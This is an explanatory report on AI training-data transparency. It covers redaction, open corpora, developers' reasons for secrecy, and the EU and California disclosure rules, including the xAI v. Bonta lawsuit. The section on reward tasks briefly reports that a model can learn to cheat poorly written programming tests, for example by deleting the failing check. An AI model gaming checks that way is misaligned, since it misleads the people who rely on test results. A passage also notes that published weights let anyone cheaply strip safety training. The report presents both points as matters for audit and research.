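For text from Common Crawl, a developer could improve on this method by publishing each page's position in the archive. Outsiders could then retrieve the same text for as long as the archive keeps it, though they would also need the developer's cleaning software to reproduce the corpus exactly. The approach doesn't work for licensed archives, users' conversations, or pages that only the developer's own crawler collected.

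### How redaction changes the audit

Developers can also remove personal details before training and publish the resulting dataset, so the public sees what the model learned from. If they train on the original and publish only the redacted version, auditors are examining a different dataset.

Removing personal data from a training corpus before publishing it can hide evidence of bias. If software has replaced every name with a placeholder, an auditor cannot check whether the corpus associates names common among Black Americans with crime. A model trained on the original text would still have learned any such association, and could apply it to a job application with such a name.

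Redaction software also misses some personal data and flags text and images that contain none. It flagged names in 1.3 million of the 12.8 million CommonPool captions in the sample, many of them wrongly, so deleting everything it flagged would alter about a tenth of the captions. In the DataComp team's own test, the face detector used to blur CommonPool images found about 91% of faces, but about 24% of what it marked was not a face. The faces it missed were smaller, darker and apparently younger than those it caught, so an auditor who studied only the faces left unblurred would have an unrepresentative sample.

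The DataComp team found that image models performed similarly whether or not faces were blurred before training. But models trained on blurred images could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance, perhaps from clothes and surroundings or from faces that the blurring software missed. Blurring therefore hides evidence that an auditor would use, while the model can still learn some of the same information.

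Partial redaction can create new risks. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers remove some personal details, models may memorise the remaining ones. CommonPool's face blurring depends on a published list of face locations. Users can switch the blurring off and use that list to extract the faces.

### Corpora that anyone may copy

The most thorough way to avoid copyright problems is to train only on text whose copyright has expired or whose owner has released it under an open licence. Two large corpora take this approach. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a project led by EleutherAI, has 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, books and government documents. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, about a third of the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining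 mix.

The Common Pile team tested whether such text is good enough by training two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of ordinary data. They did well on tests of knowledge and programming but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because openly licensed text includes few blogs and hobby sites.

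This is good evidence that open text can replace ordinary web text at that scale. But the Llama models date from 2023, and later models were trained on far more data. Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did much better on the same tests. Nobody has collected that much openly licensed text. Apertus, a Swiss model, is a compromise, trained on web pages but not on those from sites that have opted out.

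People sometimes post copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant, so a corpus of openly licensed text can contain infringing work that looks lawful. Open licences also don't address privacy. Wikipedia has articles about living people, and court records name witnesses and defendants.

A corpus that relies on US books that are certainly out of copyright will contain a lot of old-fashioned views about women and race, because most of those books appeared before 1931. Auditors can find and measure this bias because they can lawfully copy the whole corpus. Their findings will apply to the few models trained on such text, but only loosely to models trained mainly on the modern web.

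## Why most developers keep their data secret and some publish it

The law stops developers from publishing some documents, such as pirated books, private medical records and abuse images. But many developers also withhold facts they could legally publish, such as how many tokens they trained on or what share was in Spanish, so they must have other reasons for secrecy.

### How much developers disclose

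The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular study in which researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria about how they build, release and monitor their main AI model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies, which met an average of 40.69 criteria, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

Five of the criteria cover the training data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild it from the description. On average, companies met 15% of these. Eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, met none. IBM met all five, Writer (which sells AI to businesses) met two, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta met only the one on size.

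The evidence that disclosure is low is stronger than the evidence that it has fallen since 2024. The researchers rewrote the Index for 2025, keeping only nine criteria unchanged and making several stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports on themselves, down from 14, and companies that submit reports tend to score higher. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, did not submit one. Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no edition after December 2025, so there is no comparable score for 2026.

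Islam and Zaman audited models released up to August 2026, using 24 criteria from the Index. Open-weight releases met 5.2 of the criteria on average, and fully open releases met 16.1. Much of this gap exists by definition, because some of the criteria are also requirements for counting as fully open. Oddly, none of the 41 releases got credit for external access to the data, although anyone can download several of the corpora.

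Disclosure has not steadily improved, and later releases often disclosed less than earlier ones. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first three releases to 3 for V4-Flash, and Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely, 11 or more of the 17 changes would be falls about one time in six. A developer would also lose points if it kept its old methods without saying so.

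### Competition and safety

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. xAI has since argued in court that details of its training data are trade secrets.

Good training data is valuable to competitors. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A competitor that obtained the finished corpus could avoid much of the data-processing cost.

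Developers already save money this way with public corpora. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model built largely from datasets published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, along with the Olmo 3 data and other public collections. Such reuse benefits the public, but a company that hopes to sell its own model has little reason to publish its data for others to reuse.

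Competition explains some kinds of secrecy better than others. A competitor could get a rough idea of a developer's budget from the size of its corpus, or copy rules for selecting pages that took a lot of work to develop. But it would gain very little from knowing what share of the text is in Swahili. A corpus also loses value as developers find better sources and methods. A company worried only about competition could therefore publish the corpus of a model it had retired, but the largest developers have not regularly done this.

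Safety is a weaker reason for keeping data secret. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on whether openness makes language models more secure. It found that attackers can use published data and training code, but that published weights help them most, partly because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety training. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta already publish their weights while disclosing little about their data, so safety is unlikely to be their main reason for withholding it.

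A closed developer could cite safety more consistently. Safety would be a good reason to withhold a list of documents about dangerous viruses, but not the corpus's mix of languages.

### Lawsuits, contracts and poor records

Fear of lawsuits better explains why developers don't name their sources. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open corpus for their own work, while it is harder to prove that a closed model was trained on it. Even a developer that believes it acted lawfully has reason to worry, because courts are still deciding what the law allows. The researchers say this uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data.

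The risk of being sued explains why developers keep their data secret, but does not justify it. If a developer broke the law, secrecy mostly keeps the people it wronged from finding out. If it did not, secrecy saves it the expense of defending itself in court, which benefits the developer but not the public.

Contracts are a narrower obstacle. A contract may forbid a developer to publish licensed text and may also require it to keep the deal itself secret. But Wan and colleagues generally gave a company credit for explaining that a contract prevented it from answering, so contracts alone cannot explain a low score. IBM was the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed data.

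A developer whose contract forbids sharing one source can also publish the rest. The Soofi S team licensed Genios, a commercial German corpus that it cannot share, but promised to release an exact account of how much data came from each source, including Genios. People disagree about whether such a model counts as open. A widely used definition from the Open Source Initiative accepts data that the developer documents but cannot share, while stricter European proposals would require every token to be free to redistribute.

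Some developers may also have poor records. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes how this happened to a team that intended to document everything. The Apertus team, based at Swiss public universities and a supercomputing centre, had spread its corpus across staff members' personal storage and had no complete list of it. When the team began training its smaller model, the software found only part of the corpus and missed the best English web pages, mathematics and code. The team noticed that the model was getting worse and started again. Later, an automatic clean-up deleted parts of the processed corpus, which the team had to rebuild. A company that never planned to publish its data could easily have worse records.

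Ten companies that Wan and colleagues contacted did not take part in the Index. One said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

IBM met all 34 of the criteria on data, computing and other resources, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. These companies face the same courts and compete in much the same industry, so the researchers conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

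### Developers that publish their data

The Olmo team publishes the most complete data of any developer discussed here. Ettinger and colleagues released the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix, the 100 billion tokens from the next stage, and up to 100 billion more that taught the models to handle long documents. They also released the larger pools from which they selected these tokens, along with the post-training data, training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

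The licence on the pretraining mix lets anyone copy it if they credit the source. *SwaFlow* describes how a team in Japan trained a different kind of language model on the mix and published the order in which it fed the documents to its models, so outsiders can reconstruct the data used at any step of that training. However, the licence covers the collection, and the owners of the individual web pages never agreed to it.

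The Apertus team mostly publishes a list of datasets instead of one large corpus. The team trained the first Apertus models, released in September 2025, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, released in October 2026, it trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion, including images and sound. Every dataset is available for download, and the list gives its version and licence. The team also released its example answers and preference judgements.

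A list like this depends on other people keeping their datasets online. Zingg and colleagues mention a collection of books that disappeared from a public corpus and a set of Finnish news texts whose licence changed. The Apertus team lowers its legal risk by leaving out data with restrictive licences, such as those that forbid commercial use. If a site now blocks crawlers, the team also removes that site's pages from earlier crawls.

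Stanford's Marin project has published detailed accounts of how it trained its two models, and Islam and Zaman scored both 16, one point below Olmo 3. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small model, on about 11 trillion tokens of mostly public datasets and published the data mixture.

Companies publish data when it helps their business. NVIDIA sells the processors that developers use for training, so it probably gains when more people can afford to build models. Two of its datasets supplied 22% of the text in the last main pretraining stage of Apertus 1.5. But NVIDIA declined to take part in the Transparency Index, so absence from the index does not prove that a company is secretive. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model trained on processors from AMD, NVIDIA's rival. The model's developers released the data mixtures and a checkpoint from every major stage, partly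 to help others train models on AMD's hardware.

### What publishing and retraining cost

Storing a text corpus is cheap. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix takes up roughly 27 terabytes before compression, at about 4.5 bytes per token, and storing it would cost about $6,500 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens, like the one Alibaba used for Qwen 3, would cost about $39,000 a year. Downloads can cost more. Each full copy of the Olmo 3 mix would cost $1,350 at 5 cents per gigabyte, which a developer could ask the user to pay. The Olmo and Apertus teams distribute their data through Hugging Face. Images and video take up far more space than text, which is one reason some developers publish links instead of files.

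Retraining is much more expensive. Ettinger and colleagues used 1,024 processors for about 56 days to train and test their largest model, which accounts for the $2.75 million. Zingg and colleagues explain that training the same model twice with the same data and code gives slightly different results, so even someone who could afford to repeat the training would not get exactly the same weights. An outsider therefore cannot prove by retraining that a published corpus is the one the developer used. Other methods that could prove this either work only for small models or cost too much.

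Outsiders can make a cheaper, approximate check if the developer releases intermediate checkpoints. They can start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. At the speed the Olmo team reports, repeating 20 billion tokens for its largest model would take about 2,800 processor-hours, or about $5,700 at $2 an hour. This could reveal that the developer had replaced much of the data in that stretch, but probably not that it had added or removed a few documents.

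### How good the open models are

Ettinger and colleagues compared the best version of Olmo 3 with other models, including K2-V2, another fully open model, and Qwen 3, an open-weight model whose data is private. Their table gives each model's score as a percentage.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
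|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 78.1 | 57.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | 70.3 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 88.4 |
| Apertus 1.0 Instruct 70B | 0.1 | 27.9 | 9.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.9 | 67.3 | 90.2 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3 scores close to Qwen 3 overall, although its developers trained it on about a sixth as much text. Its scores may be somewhat too high, since Spiesberger and colleagues found questions from other tests in its training data. Nobody can search Qwen 3's training data in the same way. The first Apertus models did badly at mathematics partly because they had no training in working through a problem before answering. Version 1.5 adds this training, which raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the smaller model also followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones.

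All of these models are far behind the leaders of late 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index were closed and the next four were open-weight. It estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. But none of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined included the training-data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

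Fully open models are further behind. Qwen 3 was not the best model even when it came out in spring 2025, so a model at its level is now more than a year and a half behind. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail open-weight ones.

The open developers also have much less money and train on less data, so this gap does not show that publishing data makes a model worse. Using only publishable data probably does weaken a model somewhat. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality private data improves models, and the owners of such data seldom let anyone publish it. But nobody has trained a model on only publishable data with a leading company's budget, so the size of this effect on the most capable models is unknown.

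### Impossible, costly or unwelcome

The Olmo team has published trillions of tokens of web text, so publishing at that scale is possible. Developers cannot lawfully publish some other data, such as abuse images and text they agreed to keep secret when they licensed it. These exceptions may be important, but they don't prevent a developer from publishing the rest or describing what it left out.

Most of the work in publishing a corpus is sorting the data, checking licences, removing personal information and keeping records. A team that plans to publish from the start has less of this to do, while a company that combined public, licensed and pirated text years ago would first have to separate them. Olmo 3 shows that a developer can build a corpus fit for publication, but other developers may not be able to publish the ones they already have.

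The risk of lawsuits may also grow with success. Zingg and colleagues expect more scrutiny of an open model if, for example, a government uses it. The Olmo team, which works at a non-profit institute, has been left alone, but a rich company would be a more attractive target and could not assume the same treatment.

Developers could easily disclose most of the facts in the Index, but they find disclosure unwelcome. A developer must know the size of its corpus to train a model, and could estimate the mix of languages from a sample in an afternoon. Publishing either figure would take almost no effort and break no law.

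### Data that is not a fixed set of documents

So far, publishing training data has meant releasing a collection of documents. Even in pretraining, that collection can differ from the data the model was trained on. The Olmo team stopped training its largest model after 5.5 trillion tokens, so that model was never trained on about 7% of the published mix. The Apertus team ran out of some datasets near the end of its larger model's main pretraining, and the actual mixture drifted from the planned one. To know exactly what a model was trained on, an outsider needs the order of the documents and the point at which training stopped.

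The difference is greater in post-training. Zingg and colleagues' definition of open data includes synthetic text, information about how that text was made, preference judgements, and the software that sets and scores tasks. The table compares what the Olmo team released with what a commercial developer would have to release to meet that definition.

| Kind of data | What the Olmo team released | What a commercial developer would have to release |
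|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | The example answers, including their reasoning | The same, plus which models wrote the text and with what instructions |
| User conversations | Requests from a public collection | Private conversations with customers |
| Preference judgements | Pairs of better and worse answers | Judgements by paid raters and users, and the data behind any model that imitates them |
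| Reward tasks | The tasks and the training code | The tasks, the simulated workplaces or websites, the hidden tests and any models that grade answers |

Synthetic text raises few privacy problems, and a developer can publish it like any other text. But if a closed model wrote it, outsiders can't examine that model. They may also need to examine a model trained on the text to find the text's faults. Xu and colleagues found that some captions in a public image dataset still contained pieces of the instructions given to the AI model that wrote them. Their own model sometimes repeated these instructions when describing unrelated pictures. The team noticed the problem by reading their model's output, after automatic checks of the whole dataset had missed it.

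User conversations are the hardest data to publish. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and users who let a company train on their conversations have not agreed to let the public read them. Removing names would not always hide who wrote a conversation. Commercial developers therefore have a strong reason to keep this data private, even if they could publish everything else.

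Developers that keep their training data secret could still say much more about it. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI do not explain whether or how they remove a user's data from the training corpus on request. Explaining this would not expose any user. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations grouped by topic and kind of work. A similar summary of the conversations it trains on would show an auditor which languages and subjects were common, but not what the model learned from any one exchange.

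For reward tasks, the published data leaves out the attempts the model learned from. If the tests for a programming task are poorly written, the model can learn to cheat, for example by deleting the check that fails. An auditor with the tests might notice the loophole, but would need the attempts to see whether the model used it.

The developer would have to save those attempts during training, because rerunning it would produce different ones. The length of training also matters. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued the reward training of their largest model for another 21 days on 224 processors and obtained a better one, Olmo 3.1. Someone who had only the tasks could not tell how the two models would differ.

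The Olmo team also released a simpler set of tasks for studying reward training by itself. The team removed tasks that overlapped with the earlier training data, so that researchers can tell whether a model has learned to solve a problem or is remembering the answer. They cannot reliably tell the difference with an open-weight model whose pretraining data is private.

A commercial developer would have more to lose by publishing its reward tasks. Some come from specialist contractors, who could not sell them again once they were public. Other developers could train on the tasks immediately, and web crawlers would collect the answers, making the tasks less useful for testing later models. A developer could avoid most of these losses by waiting until it had stopped using the tasks before publishing them with a sample of the model's attempts.

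## Legal duties to publish a summary

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a description of their training data, but neither requires them to release any of the data. These rules are a compromise between people who want to know what models learn from and companies that regard that information as a trade secret.

### The European form

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most foundation models, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This duty also covers open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other duties. According to a recital, a passage explaining the law's purpose, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

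Developers have to follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025 after a consultation with more than 430 responses. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training, including post-training, and has three parts.

In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, and ticks a box for the amount of each kind of data. The boxes for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would fall in the same box as a corpus of 2 billion. The developer also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date of the newest data. It has to describe demographic characteristics of the data only where this is relevant and practicable and the information is readily available.

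The second part covers the sources, and the amount of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest | The names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | The sellers and the content |
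| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if already publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Pages from the developer's own crawlers | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains | The other domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether there is any, and which services it came from | The amount, and how the developer selected it |
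| Synthetic data | The models that wrote it, if they are on the market, and some information about any others | The text and the instructions for writing it |

The last field covers any other data, such as answers written by paid workers. In the third part, the developer describes how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content. The form has no field for test questions, planted documents, or text that is lawful but hazardous, so it reveals little about the risks that most worry safety researchers.

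The developer ranks domains, such as example.com, by how much content it took from each. Small companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A larger company whose crawler reached 33.1 million domains, as Common Crawl does in a month, would list 3.3 million of them (10%). That list would probably cover most of the text but omit many personal blogs and small publishers. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted site, but this is voluntary. The scope of the list caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

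The list leaves out pages that a developer took from Common Crawl. Those pages count as a public dataset, so the developer names the dataset and describes its general approach to selecting pages.

The definition of "large" also leaves gaps in the summary. A public dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind that the developer used. For a developer that used 15 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 450 billion tokens. If the 197,000 books in Books3 average 100,000 words each, the collection has about 26 billion tokens. A novelist would therefore not see Books3 named, even though a named dataset is the best lead a summary can give.

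The Commission explains that licensed data needs little detail because rights holders already know about the contracts they are party to. This makes sense for copyright, but an auditor looking for bias is not a party to them. The form also lets developers keep the exact mix of sources secret. Open Future, a European think tank that had drafted its own version of the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

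### Deadlines and penalties

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer must publish the summary by the time it releases a model in the EU, and must update the summary if it later trains the model on significant new data. For models released before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too hard to recover.

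The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but will not check whether it used particular works.

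### How developers have filled it in

At first the largest developers mostly ignored the form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* gives the example of Google, whose model card for Gemini 3 Pro listed only broad categories, including data that Google acquires or generates "in the course of its business operations".

In January 2026, researchers from Mozilla and the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for every published summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that they found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary.

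They assessed each document on up to 242 points, gave one point for a sufficient answer and half a point for a partial one, and weighted important questions more heavily. They then averaged the results into a transparency score, which measures whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which measures whether people can find and understand them.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
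|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires the least detail, so it could score well while disclosing little. The researchers also could not check most answers against the data. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, which is less reliable than two independent scores.

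Many more summaries have appeared since. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues the project, lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Small, open developers such as Pleias and the Apertus team have the best grades. All six graded summaries from OpenAI got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got C+ and C.

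The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it thinks need one. Four of these are from IBM, even though IBM disclosed more about its data than any other company in the Transparency Index.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published the form. A company that ignores a formal request can get a second one and then a fine.

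### What one summary reveals about bias

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is a typical example from a leading developer. OpenAI dated it 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after releasing the model. A reader might want to know whether GPT-5.2 learned to associate engineers with men or to favour one side in politics.

OpenAI ticked the largest size category for both text (over 10 trillion tokens) and images (over 1 billion). It described the text as multilingual "with strong English coverage" and wrote that the corpus is meant to cover a broad range of topics and regions. It did not mention gender or political opinion anywhere.

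OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl, and did not say how much of it was used. The form asks for the top 10% of domains, but OpenAI described only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", without naming any. Readers therefore cannot check for state media or compare the number of left-wing and right-wing news sites, and publishers cannot find out whether their own sites were major sources.

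The mention of Common Crawl suggests that GPT-5.2's web text probably leans left. All the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined were built largely from web pages and contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. But anyone could have guessed this about almost any chatbot without a summary.

OpenAI gave even less detail about post-training. It wrote that it and its vendors create data, for example with "experienced professionals", but not how much, on what subjects, or with what instructions. It answered "no" when asked if it had used conversations with the model, but "yes" when asked about its other products, which it said include ChatGPT and Codex. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used ChatGPT conversations.

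The synthetic data field is the most useful one for an auditor. OpenAI named GPT-5, its o-series and the GPT-4 family as models that wrote some of the text. An auditor could look up published tests of those models for gender and political bias, then test GPT-5.2 for the same biases. But OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it did not name.

Complete answers to every question on the form would have revealed little about gender bias. The form does not require a count of women and men, and Seshadri and colleagues' work on image captions shows that such counts can mislead. A full list of domains would have revealed more about political bias by showing which news sites were major sources, though not how many pages came from each.

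The Apertus team's datasets are public, so a reader of the Apertus summary can download them and count what they contain, which a reader of a closed model's summary cannot do.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, the Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act, became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes what developers must post on their websites. The twelve items are:

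1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, as a range or estimate if necessary
4. the types of data
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
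10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law calls for a "high-level summary" of the datasets but doesn't define the term or provide a form, and developers have interpreted it loosely. OpenAI posted one disclosure for all its systems. It groups the data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, and user information, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. Anthropic also posted a disclosure. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both as general, "OpenAI’s particularly so".

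Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright holders cannot tell from OpenAI's disclosure whether the company used their work, and that nobody can use it to assess whether the data could harm particular groups. Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would help, because a list of contents leaves out the reasons for including them. For example, nobody outside companies like OpenAI knows how their crawlers prioritise pages, and research on crawlers has found that such priorities can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Knowing the reasons would help people contest a developer's choices but not measure the resulting bias, since a developer can have a sensible reason for a filter without knowing whose writing it removes, as with the word list used for C4.

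### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to stop him from enforcing the law, which took effect three days later. The company makes three constitutional arguments.

xAI's first argument is that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets by making it publish them. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that trade secrets can be property. According to Sokhansanj, such a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep the information confidential. The law reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI because the company could not have known of the duty when it built its earlier models. But xAI must also show that the law requires it to publish a trade secret, and its competitors have posted broad summaries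 that appear to contain none. xAI's own summary is similarly broad.

xAI's second argument is that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. US courts usually let the government require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products. xAI wants courts to limit that rule to cases such as preventing deceptive advertising, and to apply strict scrutiny to this law. California would then have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. xAI also suggests that concern about AI bias partly motivated the law, which would make its subject politically controversial. Sokhansanj points out that the law does not require developers to report on bias.

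The third argument is that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must disclose.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bernal found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted. On the evidence so far, xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bernal later paused the case while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

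California told the appeals court that the law makes companies disclose facts that help consumers choose between models. Attorney General Bonta called this "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that xAI had not identified any particular trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

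The state defends the law partly because the summaries could help people work out where a model's biases come from, but it also insists that the summaries are too general to reveal secrets. This position is awkward because a summary detailed enough to explain a bias would be much more likely to contain something competitors could use.

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, and developers still had to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to block AB 2013 temporarily, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional questions. The court's reasoning could still affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the judges apply strict scrutiny and find that AB 2013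 fails it, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

### Why mandated disclosures fail

Even if AB 2013 survives, it may not achieve much. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between laws like this one and their aims.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it requires developers to disclose. Both laws require only documentation. From that alone, people usually cannot find out whether a developer used their personal information, and auditors cannot judge whether a corpus represents a population. Shen and colleagues cite Guha and others, who call this mismatch regulation's own "alignment problem," in which disclosure rules are cheap and easy to adopt but may not give consumers protection they can act on.

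The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone enforces. Supporters of disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, which Shen and colleagues consider a discouraging example. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors can sue each other over such labels, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did over a Coca-Cola drink, but consumers have no federal right to sue.

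Training data is harder to check than food because people who buy access to a chatbot cannot measure what is in the data it was trained on, whereas anyone can buy a packet of cereal and send it to a laboratory.

Enforcement also looks weak in California. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. The attorney general would probably have to use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but they must show they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they cannot collect the penalties. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

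A developer whose summary would expose it to lawsuits might therefore prefer to break the law and publish nothing. If it admitted to training on 10,000 pirated books and lost a copyright case over them, it would normally owe at least $7.5 million. If it published nothing, and a court counted every day of a year as a separate violation, the penalty would be at most $912,500. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to change this calculation, if the Commission is willing to impose it.

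The impact gap arises when accurate information doesn't change what developers do. Americans who take out a federal home loan can face 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and have not stopped predatory lending. Research on other disclosure laws suggests that they work only when the information changes what readers do, which then changes what companies do. Someone who disliked OpenAI's use of web text would have trouble finding a capable model trained without it, so OpenAI faces little pressure to change.

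Companies can also protect themselves by disclosing too much. After US law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company is less likely to be punished for declaring sesame than for omitting it. An AI developer can declare that its data may include copyrighted and personal material, but this is true of nearly every web corpus, so readers learn little from it.

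### The case for a cheap baseline

Defenders of summaries can reply that critics expect too much of them. The Commission describes its form as a "common minimal baseline", and its main purpose is to help people exercise legal rights, which even basic facts can do. A publisher who learns a crawler's name can block it from future visits. An illustrator who learns which dataset a developer used, and when it collected the images, knows where to look for their drawings. Users who learn that a company trains on their conversations can opt out where the company allows it.

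Preparing a summary also takes little work. Small teams with public data have produced the best summaries, so the form is not too difficult for a company with thousands of employees. It takes more work for a company with poor records, but the rules are more lenient for older models.

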